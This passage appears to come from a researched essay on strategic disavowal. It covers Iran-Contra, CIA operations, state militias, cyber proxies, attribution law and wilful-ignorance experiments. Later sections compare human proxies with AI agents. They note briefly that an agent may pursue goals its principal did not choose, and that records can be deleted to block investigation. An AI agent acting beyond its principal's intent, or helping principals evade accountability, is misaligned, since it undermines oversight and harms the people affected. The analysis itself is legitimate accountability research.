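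The files on that operation contain several memoranda of contacts with the White House between 15 September and 15 October, but none of substance for the week before the attack on Schneider. That gap could mean the CIA had stopped consulting the White House, or that nobody wrote the conversations down. One official's calendar records at least one contact that week.

The Church Committee could not prove what the presidents knew, but it held them responsible, reasoning that they should have known. That standard does not require establishing motive. A committee could adopt it more easily than a court could, because the senators were not deciding anyone's guilt.

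Officials also influenced the outcome through their choice of intermediary. The head of the CIA's Africa division recommended one agent for the Congo because he would carry out a morally wrong order without pangs of conscience, writing that the agent "can rationalize all actions."

The outsiders the CIA worked through were hard to control once they were involved. The gangsters hired to kill Castro used their work for the agency to avoid prosecution. When the CIA asked the Dominican dissidents to call off their attack on Trujillo, they replied that the assassination was their own affair. In the payoff model, this trouble is part of C, the cost of the agent's other errors. Governments that work through militias or hacking groups face it too.

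### The adviser who did not ask

The Iran-Contra affair followed Congress's decision in 1984 to cut off military aid to the contras, rebels who were fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. President Ronald Reagan's staff went on raising money for them. They were also secretly selling missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages, and Oliver North, a marine officer on the National Security Council staff, passed about $4 million of the proceeds to the contras. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, allowed the transfer without telling Reagan, and said outright that he did so to let the president deny knowledge of it.

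Poindexter told Congress in July 1987, in testimony reproduced by Brown University, that he had made "a very deliberate decision not to ask the President" in order to insulate Reagan and give him deniability if the story leaked. He said he was sure Reagan would have approved. But in Time's *The Admiral Takes the Hit*, White House chief of staff Howard Baker quotes Reagan as saying he would have stopped the diversion if he had known about it.

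If Poindexter's testimony is true, deniability was one reason he kept President Reagan ignorant. On this account, Poindexter, the agent, arranged the deniability himself, and Reagan, the principal, had not asked for this protection and did not know he had it. The case fits the definition of strategic disavowal only if Reagan kept control loose partly to gain such protection.

Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair, could establish that Reagan's control was loose, but not the motive. *President Reagan*, a chapter of Walsh's final report, concludes that Reagan "created the conditions which made possible the crimes committed by others". Reagan had told his staff to keep the contras together "body and soul" and also to obey the law, objectives Walsh called virtually incompatible. He had bypassed Congress on the Iran sales without setting up any other system of accountability,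 and he did not monitor what he had authorised. The insurer did much the same when it gave its agent only a sales target and left it to deal with the obstacles.

Walsh, the Independent Counsel, found no direct evidence that Reagan knew money from the arms sales to Iran was being diverted to the contras, but he doubted that Reagan would have tolerated Iran's conduct during 1986 without knowing. North had destroyed the records that might have shown whether Reagan knew. The majority report in Congress had blamed a "cabal of zealots" on the National Security Council staff, but Walsh traced the affair to two policies that Reagan himself had set.

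What happened after the exposure is better documented. According to the Independent Counsel, in November 1986 Reagan allowed his advisers to circulate a false account that he had neither known of nor authorised the 1985 missile shipments. Poindexter told Congress that on 21 November he tore up a document in which Reagan had approved one of the shipments. Poindexter considered it politically embarrassing, and an aide had remarked that investigators would "have a field day with this".

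Poindexter also deleted 5,012 of his computer messages, and North deleted 736. According to the Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, the White House routinely kept backup tapes for two weeks, and the staff who ran the system saved the existing tapes when the affair broke. Investigators recovered most of the messages because the two men did not control these copies.

Poindexter's story changed with his circumstances. He told Congress that "the buck stops here with me", under immunity that kept prosecutors from using his testimony against him. At his trial in 1990, he argued that Reagan had approved what he did. The jury convicted him of five felonies, but an appeals court overturned the convictions because his testimony to Congress might have influenced the evidence. An intermediary's confession that he acted alone is therefore weak evidence when confessing carries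 little risk for him, and so is his later claim that he had orders.

### Putting the president's name on paper

Congress had already tried to end this kind of ignorance. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation abroad unless the president found it important to national security and reported it to Congress. The president's decision became known as a finding. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) quotes William Daugherty, a former CIA officer, who called the change the "practical death" of plausible deniability.

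Iran-Contra exposed two weaknesses in the law, which required a finding before the CIA spent any money but did not require the finding to be in writing or expressly forbid a retroactive one. Poindexter tore up a finding that Reagan had signed in December 1985 to approve the CIA's part in a missile shipment the month before. He recalled one or two other retroactive findings from his time at the White House. Retroactive approval lets a president see how an operation turns out before he signs.

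Reagan closed both loopholes by directive in 1987 (Congressional Research Service, 2006), and Congress put the changes into law in 1991. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, the new act also replaced Hughes-Ryan and contained the first statutory definition of covert action. The current U.S. Code section, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires a finding to be in writing unless the country has to act immediately. In that case, the president's staff must record the decision at once and produce the written finding within 48 hours.

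The president can no longer tell Congress that he was not asked to approve an operation that goes through this procedure. The United States can still deny the operation to everyone else, because findings are nearly always secret. Congress thus preserved the deniability that NSC 10/2 was meant to provide, while trying to end officials' later use of it to shield the president.

The procedure still depends on somebody starting it. Nobody asked for a finding on the diversion to the contras, and a stricter rule about the form of findings would not have produced one. A broad finding can also have the same problem as general instructions, since a president who approves an objective has not necessarily approved each method. Written authorisation for an AI agent would have the same weakness if it recorded only the goal.

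Reporting to Congress also has limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) notes that the intelligence committees should normally receive a finding before the operation starts, but members of Congress get some intelligence notifications only as briefings, with no written record or note-taking. Cormac and Aldrich observe that some special forces missions now closely resemble covert action, although Washington has long treated the two as separate.

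### Whether anyone has to believe the denial

Cormac and Aldrich argue that plausible deniability was largely a myth even during the Cold War. American newspapers reported on the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs, and in the 1980s Reagan hinted openly that the United States was arming the Afghan resistance. In their view, scholars have confused visibility with acknowledgement. An operation can be obvious to everyone and still be useful, as long as the government behind it never admits its role.

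In 1964, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's part, from merely "deniable" ones. In a deniable operation, the evidence pointed to Britain, but ministers thought they could get away with denying involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

A denial can help even when it isn't believed, because the other side may prefer not to challenge it. Cormac and Aldrich draw on the political scientist Austin Carson, who argues that rival states sometimes collude to maintain a fiction of secrecy because open acknowledgement would pressure both to escalate. They apply the idea to February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria and the lack of open acknowledgement helped defuse the crisis.

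A government can also use a visible operation to send a message. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was sending arms to Afghanistan, partly because a denial would have eased the pressure on the Soviet Union to negotiate.

In the payoff model, a denial that works in this way leaves a2 high, because everyone knows who was responsible, but reduces the sanction, S, because the injured state chooses not to respond in full. An experiment by Lauren Sukin and Kathryn Hedgecock, described in the Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts*, partly supports this. They gave 735 US military cadets scenarios in which an attacker used cyber operations or proxy organisations to hide its role. Deniability made the cadets more likely to escalate but lowered the intensity of the escalation. These were hypothetical choices by trainees, and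 real governments have more to lose.

Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who each denial is for. Gregory Treverton, who worked for the Church Committee and later wrote a history of covert action, said that early operations were meant to let the government argue that it had not been involved "and failing that, at least the President". The government's denial is aimed at other states, which usually can't compel it to produce documents and which decide for themselves whether to retaliate. A president who denies knowledge faces legislators, prosecutors and voters at home, some of whom can demand the files and have no interest in keeping up the fiction, so that denial does need to survive the evidence. Poindexter evidently tore up the finding for this reason.

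A company that blames its AI agent is usually closer to the president's position than to the state's, because courts and regulators can order the company to hand over records. It might benefit from something like the collusion Carson describes if a regulator preferred not to know, but it could not rely on that.

Anyone arguing for implausible deniability also risks mistaking a lucky result for a plan. Cormac and Aldrich note that Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs and suggest that exposure made him look active. They also report that the figure astounded him, so he is unlikely to have counted on it. British raids in Indonesia in the 1960s were visible to their target but failed as a signal because communication within the Indonesian army was poor.

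### The operations nobody has found

This section covers only operations that were exposed. If nine out of ten disavowals succeeded, the archives would contain only the tenth, and a historian might conclude that deniability nearly always fails. Cormac and Aldrich accept that some operations have stayed secret because their deniability worked, though they think the known cases are enough to challenge the orthodox view. The known cases show that a denial can be useful without being believed, but they cannot show how often a believable denial succeeds.

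The sample is probably also misleading about how tightly operations were controlled. Unsupervised agents make more mistakes and attract more attention, so loosely run operations may come to light more often. Most of the documents are also American, because Congress had the power to demand them.

President Gerald Ford tried to keep the assassination report secret in 1975, but the senators published it. They concluded, among other things, that the CIA had withdrawn its active support from the group that attacked Schneider. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the CIA had withheld from the senators records of $35,000 in "hush money" that it paid to Schneider's killers to help them flee Chile.

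## Data on militias, rebel proxies and hired hackers

The covert operations that historians can study are mostly American, and all of them came to light. Political scientists have looked for a wider sample by studying proxy forces, which are armed or hacking groups that serve a state's aims without formally belonging to it. With data on dozens of governments, these researchers can examine whether unacknowledged groups are more common where a government has more to gain from denying its links to them.

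During the war in Darfur, reports alleged that Sudanese government helicopters were dropping supplies to the Janjaweed, a militia responsible for atrocities there. The government replied that it was disarming the group. Janjaweed commanders later described how the government had sponsored and worked with them. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2015), in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, ask why a state would give supplies to a militia when its own army was short of them.

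### Reasons to use a proxy

Escaping blame is only one possible reason for a state to use proxies. Salehyan, in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (2010), treats a foreign sponsor and a rebel group as principal and agent. The sponsor avoids confronting another state directly, and the rebels may have knowledge or skills that the sponsor lacks. But the sponsor gives up some control over its foreign policy, because the rebels can take risks it did not want or even turn against it. Byman and Kreps (2010) applied the same analysis to state-sponsored terrorist groups, whose priorities can also differ from their sponsors'.

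Governments that use militias at home have similar reasons. Carey and Mitchell (2016) point out that local recruits often know who the insurgents are, and that a government can mobilise a militia faster than an army with a strict chain of command. They also call deniability a "key motivation".

A government's use of a proxy is weak evidence that it wants deniability, because a proxy can be cheaper, faster and more familiar with the area even if everyone knows who is behind it. Some sponsors openly acknowledge their support, and *Committed sponsors* gives the example of Syria's support for Hezbollah. A better test is whether governments use more unacknowledged militias when denial is worth more to them, after allowing for war, poverty and the size of the army.

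### Which governments keep unofficial militias

Carey and colleagues ran this test on a database of 218 informal ties between governments and militias, in more than 60 countries from 1981 to 2007. A tie is informal if the government does not officially acknowledge it. Each observation is one country in one year, and 42 per cent of the observations with an informal tie fell outside armed conflict, so war cannot be the whole explanation.

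The researchers expected governments to use militias where somebody would punish open repression but would struggle to prove the government's link to the group. In a weak democracy, voters can punish their leaders, but the press may not be free enough to expose everything. A government that depends on aid from democracies could lose that aid, but distant donors will find the government's conduct harder to monitor.

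Their analysis covers 3,270 observations up to 2005 and mainly uses logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a tie. Weak democracies had about 1.7 times the odds of weak autocracies, after adjusting for unrest, civil war, wealth and population. In a more flexible model, weak democracies were three times as likely as strong autocracies to have an informal militia, and 1.4 times as likely as strong democracies.

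Aid from democracies made a tie more likely, while aid from autocracies made it less likely. This is the paper's most persuasive result because money alone can't easily explain it. A government can buy weapons with aid from any donor, but a democratic donor is more likely to object to repression.

The combination of aid and distance had the largest effect. A country suffering civil violence had an estimated 20 per cent chance of having an informal militia if it bordered a democracy and received no aid from democracies. The chance was over 80 per cent if it received a lot of aid from democracies and was more than 1,500 kilometres from the nearest one. The second estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 50 to 90 per cent.

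The pattern resembles the payoff model, in which loose control is most advantageous when the sanction is moderate. Leaders of strong autocracies face little punishment at home and can use their own police, while leaders of full democracies face more punishment and scrutiny. Leaders of weak democracies fall in between, where deniability is most useful.

The result held when the researchers left out every country that had a civil war. It also held when they controlled for the number of soldiers per head, which makes a weak army a less likely explanation. They then fitted their models to the years up to 2001 and used them to predict 2002 to 2005. A model based on disorder, wealth and population had an average squared error of 0.10, and adding the measures of accountability reduced it to 0.03.

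Disorder still matters a great deal. On a standard measure of model fit that penalises complexity (lower is better), the disorder model scored 1,038, the model with only accountability measures scored 1,123, and the combined model scored 1,003. The comparison slightly favours the disorder model, which also included wealth and population. But the results suggest that the wish to avoid blame adds to the practical motives for using militias rather than replacing them.

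A more awkward weakness is that the data include only ties that somebody noticed. A closed autocracy may appear to have few informal militias because local journalists could not report them. The bias should run the other way for distance. Remote militias are also harder for researchers to find, so the true effect of distance could be larger than the estimate.

In 1991, donors pressed Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, to legalise opposition parties. Carey and colleagues cite earlier research showing that his government then shifted towards violence by hit squads and party youth wings, as governments in Cameroon and Rwanda also did. The timing fits a government that wanted to keep its aid while denying its role in the violence. But the donors' pressure also meant that Moi had new rivals to intimidate, so deniability may not have been the only reason for the shift.

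### Whether armies leave the atrocities to militias

Cohen and Nordås (2015), in *Do States Delegate Shameful Violence to Militias?*, studied all militias in armed conflicts from 1989 to 2009 and found that state forces committed sexual violence alongside militias rather than leaving it to them. One might expect states that use militias to avoid blame to delegate sexual violence, because a government should be especially keen to disown it. Cohen and Nordås's earlier brief, *Sexual Violence by Militias in African Conflicts* (2012), reported that only 30 per cent of militias in African conflicts committed sexual violence, and that where they did, state forces were also reported as perpetrators.

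Militias that had recruited children committed more sexual violence, perhaps because shared violence bound recruits to one another. Militias that a state had trained also committed more. The link to state training makes it harder for governments to blame the violence on indiscipline, though it doesn't show that their instructors taught or encouraged rape.

Nordås (2015), in *Civilian Targeting by Militias*, concludes from this and related research that states often control militias they claim not to control, and that the evidence contradicts the assumption that states delegate atrocities for deniability. *The Blame Game*, a dissertation on militias in civil wars, raises the related puzzles of why some governments with militias still use regular troops for abuses, and why militias also appear in states where no institution could hold the government to account.

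Carey and colleagues answer that a militia need not replace the army to be useful. They argue that the government and the militia collude and both commit abuses, and that the militia makes it harder to tell who was responsible for what. Both sides of the debate cite Syria. Carey and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the government recruited members of the Shabiha militia from prisons in 2011 to take the blame for atrocities. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Governments Don't Outsource Atrocities to Militias. Here's What Really Happens* cites a United Nations inquiry that blamed many of the atrocities on the Syrian army as well as the militias.

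The reply reconciles the two sets of results, but it makes the theory harder to test. If restraint by the army would have counted as evidence of blame-shifting, a lack of restraint should count somewhat against blame-shifting. Cohen and Nordås have good evidence against a clean division of labour in which militias commit sexual violence and the army refrains. They have less evidence against the weaker claim that a government keeps a militia partly to confuse investigators, because a government could want that confusion even while its own soldiers commit the same crimes.

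### Wanting abuse or failing to prevent it

Mitchell, Carey and Butler (2014), in *The Impact of Pro-Government Militias on Human Rights Violations*, used global data for 1982 to 2007 and found a higher risk of repression where governments worked with informal militias. They expected this because governments find it harder to train and control such groups than their own forces, and because governments can use them for repression while avoiding responsibility. Both explanations predict the same increase, so the increase alone doesn't show whether governments failed to prevent abuse or wanted it. Causation could also run the other way, since a government already planning repression may set up a militia to help.

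Foreign sponsors provide a slightly better test, because they differ in how much they mind abuse. In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) combined data on foreign support for rebel groups with data on deliberate violence against civilians. They argue that rebels with foreign money have less reason to win over the local population, because they no longer depend on it for resources. A sponsor could therefore make abuse more likely without wanting or even considering it.

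They also found that democracies with strong human rights lobbies were more likely to restrain the groups they funded, and that rebels with several sponsors were harder for any one of them to restrain. If some sponsors can reduce abuse, others probably could too, which meets one of the conditions for strategic disavowal. However, democracies may simply choose less brutal rebels to fund. And a sponsor that could prevent abuse but doesn't may be indifferent to it, or think the rebels will lose if it interferes.

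None of the four statistical studies distinguishes principals who wanted abuse from those who failed to prevent it, because none observes what the principal intended. Carey and colleagues come closest to isolating a motive, but it is the motive for having an unofficial militia, and they measure whether a government has ties to such a militia, not whether the militia abuses anyone. A sharper study would look at what sponsors do after they learn of an atrocity. If a government cuts off a militia for selling its weapons but keeps supplying one that massacres villagers, that shows it can control its agents when it wants to.

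### How distance helps a state in court

An injured country can hold a state legally responsible for an act only if it can attribute the act to that state. The conduct of a state's own organs, such as its army, is attributed to it automatically. For outsiders, the main rule is Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a widely used statement of international law. Article 8 covers people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control this requires.

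The International Court of Justice set the stricter test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, the rebels whom President Reagan's staff later funded in secret. The judges held that this support did not make the contras' atrocities American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them. The United States still lost much of the case because it was responsible for its own conduct, including arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours.

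In 1999 the appeal judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that test as too strict for organised armed groups. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, they held that overall control was enough. A state has overall control if it pays and equips a group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, even if it gives no instructions about a particular crime.

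Suppose a state pays and arms a militia across its border. The state's officers sit in the militia's headquarters and help plan a campaign. They take no part in the capture of one village, where militiamen shoot forty prisoners, and nobody can show that the state ordered the killings. The table gives the likely result for this case and for two variations.

| The state's role | Are the killings its act under effective control? | Are they its act under overall control? |
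|---|---|---|
| Pays and arms the militia, and does nothing more | No | No |
| Also helps to plan the campaign, but not the attack on the village | No | Yes |
| Also directs the attack on the village | Probably | Yes |

Under the effective control test, a state can improve its legal position by keeping its officers away from the attack, even though they are best placed to stop the shooting. The overall control test removes that advantage, but a state can still avoid responsibility under either test by sending only money and weapons.

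The International Court of Justice returned to the question in 2007 in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered several thousand men and boys in 1995. The judges kept the effective control test. They thought the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, but objected that it stretched a state's responsibility too far beyond its own conduct. Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb forces substantial support, but Bosnia had not proved that Serbia instructed them to commit genocide or had effective control of the operation.

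This caution is defensible, because a state that arms an ally does not choose everything the ally does, and a very broad rule would treat it as though it had. But the same caution also protects a state that armed a group expecting atrocities and hoping to disown them, unless someone can prove the state's part in the operation.

The tests do not show whether individual officials escape punishment. Carey and colleagues cite the acquittal of two Serbian security officials, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, as a case where even a flimsy denial succeeded. The judges accepted that the two men had aided militias but not that they had planned or ordered the crimes. This distance from the crimes delayed their punishment by many years, but appeal judges overturned the acquittals in 2015 and a retrial ended in convictions.

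### The duty to take care

A duty of due diligence makes it less useful for a state to keep its distance from the people who cause harm, because the state can be responsible for failing to prevent the harm even if it did not control them. In the Bosnian case, Serbia had a duty under the Genocide Convention to use its influence once it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide. The judges found that Serbia had done nothing to prevent the killings, but they awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have stopped the genocide by trying.

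In the payoff model, due diligence makes it easier to hold the principal responsible, but for a lesser wrong, so the sanction may be small. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026), a study of hackers who serve Russia's aims, notes that governments have not agreed whether the duty applies only when a state knows of harmful hacking on its territory or also when it ought to have known. If only actual knowledge counted, a state could avoid responsibility under this duty by not looking for such hacking.

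Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts accepted a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful hacking. According to Chatham House, most states that have published a position regard due diligence as binding, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not regard it as customary law. France and Switzerland have said that a breach could justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps that an injured state takes to make another comply.

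The duty requires only reasonable effort, so a poor state with few investigators can meet it even while hackers continue to operate. Chatham House reports no sign that Russia has investigated the large amount of cybercrime coming from its territory, and expects the duty to have little practical effect there.

### State-linked hackers

Hackers should make good proxies, because a victim may struggle to find out even which country an attack came from. Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), which Mannan (2020) reviews in *Projecting Power*, describes three ways for a state to work with them. A state can delegate tasks to hackers under close supervision, orchestrate them by supporting a group that shares its aims, or tolerate them. Maurer defines a proxy broadly enough to include groups that a state only helps passively.

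Tolerance is the closest of these to loose control. American contractors are under the tightest control. The government screens the firms, bars their staff from remote work, and seats some of those staff in the same building as the officials they serve. Maurer thinks states should aim for this level of control because it reduces the risk that a proxy will act on its own.

A state can also keep close control of hackers while preserving deniability. In a 2018 criminal complaint, US prosecutors alleged that the company Chosun Expo was a front for the North Korean government. It employed one of the hackers accused over the attempt to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank, of which $81 million was taken. The company also did ordinary programming for paying customers. A manager supervised the staff, and a separate political attaché monitored them. If the complaint is right, North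 Korea firmly controlled the company while appearing separate from it, which makes this a covert operation like the U-2 flights rather than strategic disavowal.

States have many reasons besides deniability to hire hackers. Mannan notes that many private groups had hacking skills before governments did, that some governments struggle to recruit their own experts, and that hackers with official ties may be less inclined to attack the government. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars* describes hackers for hire as increasingly central to economic espionage, but this trend could reflect their skill as easily as their deniability.

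*Accountability and cyber conflict* argues that leaders use fewer cyber proxies if they are likely to answer for them at home, which would explain why more states don't outsource hacking even though it is easy. This seems to contradict the militia data, in which the prospect of punishment encouraged governments to use unofficial groups. Both could be true if moderate accountability makes deniability valuable but strong accountability makes exposure too damaging to risk. However, that explanation would fit any result unless researchers specify in advance the level of accountability at which proxy use should start to fall.

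Justin Canfil's *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) challenges the assumption that cyber proxies provide deniability, and argues that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. In an earlier article, *Honing Cyber Attribution*, he warned against inferring a state's involvement from the sophistication of an attack, since a state may have helped or hired a less official group.

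Recent experience partly supports him. Chatham House says that cooperation between governments and security companies has greatly improved technical attribution, and governments now name the states behind attacks more often. In 2020, American prosecutors accused six Russian military intelligence officers of spreading destructive software around the world. The officers worked for a state organ, so identifying them also identified Russia. When the hackers belong to a criminal gang that Russia merely tolerates, investigators can identify them and still be unable to prove the state's role.

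Chatham House argues that the disorder among Russia's proxies helps the state by confusing outsiders about who is responsible. The state's relationship with a proxy can also change. The Wagner Group was formally a private military company, but after its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in 2023, the defence ministry took direct charge of many of its African operations.

Better attribution has had less legal effect. Chatham House found that no state had explicitly linked a public accusation of hacking to a breach of international law. Some governments lack evidence they can disclose, some fear retaliation, and some prefer vague rules because they conduct cyber operations themselves. A sponsor may therefore avoid legal consequences even after its denial has failed.

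*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) offers evidence that proxies reduce retaliation too. In the experiment, American cadets each read about an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four US soldiers and eight civilians, then chose a response. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or a group with no named sponsor, and it used either conventional weapons or a cyberattack.

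When the Iranian army attacked, 27 per cent of the cadets wanted an armed strike on Iran. When an Iranian-sponsored group attacked, only 7 per cent did, although 71 per cent of the cadets in that condition thought the group had strong ties to Iran.

But Iran never denies anything in the scenario, and the cadets may have thought that sponsoring a group is less serious than attacking with one's own army. The experiment cannot distinguish a sponsor that seems less guilty from one that has hidden its guilt.

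Deniable attacks seem to make escalation more likely, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Cadets escalated after 41 per cent of cyberattacks and 5 per cent of armed attacks, but they had fewer ways to escalate further after an armed attack. Sukin and Hedgecock checked this by comparing the cadets' answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by the sponsored group, 54 per cent escalated, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance.

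### How far software resembles a proxy

Like other proxies, an AI agent can be cheap, quick to deploy and skilled at work that its principal cannot do. Chatham House observes that the rules on attribution date from a time when proxies usually needed a state to supply their weapons, whereas criminals can now buy hacking tools without any state's help. AI agents are also available to anyone, including the state hackers who already use them, so possessing one does not point to a sponsor.

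Militias and hackers also have interests of their own. They loot, settle scores, recruit violent people and sell their services to others, so it is believable that they acted without orders. An AI agent has no family to avenge and does not need money. It may still pursue a goal its principal did not choose, but the cause then lies in its training, instructions, tools or somebody's interference, all of which investigators can examine if the records survive. The statistics on militias therefore cannot predict how often AI agents will misbehave, and some of the abuses they cover, such as child recruitment, have no equivalent in software.

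A human proxy can also turn against its sponsor. The Janjaweed commanders talked, and a hacker facing prison can offer evidence in return for a shorter sentence. International criminal law gives both a reason to hesitate, because it applies to individuals whether or not a court can attribute their acts to a state. Prosecutors can't threaten an AI agent with prison or offer it a shorter sentence. They can question it, but it may keep no memory of the event, and its account of its reasons may be wrong.

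Investigators can, however, rerun an AI agent, which they can't do with a militia. Using the same model, instructions and tools, they could repeat the task hundreds of times to see how often the misconduct occurs, then change the instructions and compare. A principal can defeat this test by deleting the records or replacing the model. Either step is less risky than silencing a human proxy, the nearest equivalent, and easier to present as routine.

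An AI agent may distance a state from legal responsibility less than a militia does. Article 8 concerns the conduct of persons, and an AI agent is not a person in international law. If a state's own officers launch one, the natural reading is that they have used a tool, so a court would examine their conduct as if they had released a computer virus. Whether they foresaw the result could still affect whether the state broke a particular rule. The control tests matter again if a private company or a criminal gang runs the agent, because an injured state must then link the agent to the people who ran it and those people to the government.

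## Experiments on wilful ignorance and human intermediaries

Laboratory experiments can provide more direct evidence of motive than the militia data, because researchers can give some participants an excuse for selfish behaviour and withhold it from others.

Most of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, divides some money with an anonymous recipient who has no say. Someone who cared only about money would keep as much as possible, but many dictators give some away. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether dictators give because they want the recipient to have the money or because they dislike looking unfair.

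### Choosing not to know

In the basic version, dictators could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or take $5 and leave the recipient $5. Of the 19 dictators, 14 (74 per cent) chose the equal split, which cost them only $1.

In the hidden-information version, dictators still saw that they would get $6 or $5, but not what the recipient would get. The recipient's payoffs were randomly either the same as before or swapped, so that the $6 option also gave the recipient more. Dictators could find out which for free by clicking a button. Of 32 dictators, 14 never clicked. Among the 16 who faced the original payoffs, only 6 (38 per cent) made the fair choice.

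The last version gave dictators something like plausible deniability. They saw all the payoffs, but a computer could cut them off at a random moment and pick one of the two options with equal probability. The recipient learned the outcome but not who had chosen it. Dictators had enough time to decide, yet 7 of 29 let the computer cut them off. Of the 22 who chose, 10 (45 per cent) picked the fair option.

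Participants could have acted as fairly in the later versions as in the first. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. The term "moral wiggle room" comes from their paper.

The groups were so small that if three more of the 16 dictators with hidden information had chosen fairly, the share of fair choices would have been 56 per cent instead of 38. The result matters mainly because other researchers have repeated it many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title as the original paper, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, where even the experimenters could not link a choice to a person. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, pooled 14 published studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 per cent)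 stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original figure. The rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 per cent.

The largest analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) by Linh Vu and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could easily learn the consequences of their choices, 40 per cent avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when researchers told participants the consequences. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, two of the researchers report that the share of altruistic choices fell from 55 to 39 per cent.

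If the whole 16-point fall came from the 40% who stayed ignorant, about two in five of them would have been fair had they known the facts. The others would have taken the money anyway, or were not using ignorance as an excuse. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory may explain a sizeable part of the ignorance.

Carelessness cannot explain all of the ignorance. People who asked for the information were seven points more likely to act altruistically than people who received it without asking. If clicking the button had been random, the two groups should have behaved alike. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) found that many people would look at the recipient's payoffs after making their decision but not before. Clicking took the same effort either way, but once they had decided, the information could no longer oblige them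 to give up any money.

People don't always choose ignorance for selfish reasons. Grossman and Hua describe people who avoid looking at payoffs so that they won't be tempted to be less generous, though such cases are rare and often disappear with small changes to the experiment. Some researchers have found no effect of moral wiggle room, including in Norwegian samples and in games based on trust. Nobody has a good explanation for why the effect appears in some settings but not others.

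### What happens when ignorance takes effort

In the original experiment, dictators who did nothing stayed ignorant of the payoffs. Zachary Grossman varied this default in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014). When dictators had to click to learn the payoffs, 45 per cent remained ignorant. The figure fell to 25 per cent when they had to click one button to learn the payoffs or another to stay ignorant, and to 3 per cent when they learned the payoffs unless they clicked to avoid them.

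Grossman argues that ignorance stops working as an excuse when a dictator has to choose it. She can't think that she never got round to looking, as she could if ignorance were the default, because she clicked a button to stay ignorant and so knows that she didn't want to find out. Grossman also had some dictators state in advance what they would do under each set of payoffs. Most of them then looked even though ignorance was the default, which is further evidence against laziness as the explanation for staying ignorant.

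If an insurer's software keeps no records unless somebody turns them on, its sales director can stay ignorant by doing nothing. If she had to turn the records off, she would have to choose ignorance actively, as the 3 per cent did. But the drop in ignorance may be smaller where she stands to gain more than a dollar, and it isn't dependable even in the laboratory. Grossman and Hua cite one replication in which ignorance stayed common although people had to choose it actively. They also report that small changes to the wording of the question can have large effects, and that putting the choice of whether to look on a separate screen greatly reduced ignorance in one study but made almost no difference in another.

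### Hiring someone to be selfish

Unlike a dictator with a button, who avoids learning a fact, a principal with an intermediary can know all the facts and still avoid making the decision. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) tested whether people use intermediaries for this purpose. In three experiments, principals repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. The agents had no special skill or information, so the principals had no ordinary business reason to hire them.

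Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Agents did better when more principals hired them, so an agent who gave generously risked losing clients to a less generous one. Principals could look at what agents had done in earlier rounds and hire accordingly, so they didn't have to order an agent to be selfish.

Hamman and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker sense of responsibility on both sides. The principal feels less responsible because somebody else set the amount, while the agent feels he is only doing what his client wants. The amount given can then be lower than either would have chosen alone.

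Other experiments suggest that this depends on how principals and agents come together. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, principals could make the decision themselves or delegate it to an agent, and they made it themselves nearly half the time. Those who did gave less than agents did. People who delegated in most rounds were more generous on average than people who seldom delegated. Some selfish people evidently prefer to decide for themselves, perhaps because an agent might give away too much.

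*Delegated Social Responsibility* (2026) had principals set targets and wages for agents whose choices affected a third party. The principals set ethically constrained targets even though the contracts were not enforceable, but on average the agents still took money from the third party. The principals' targets count against the assumption that principals delegate decisions in order to have bad things done. A principal who has to state a target may behave better than one who only picks an agent, though the experiment did not compare the two.

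### Whom the victims punish

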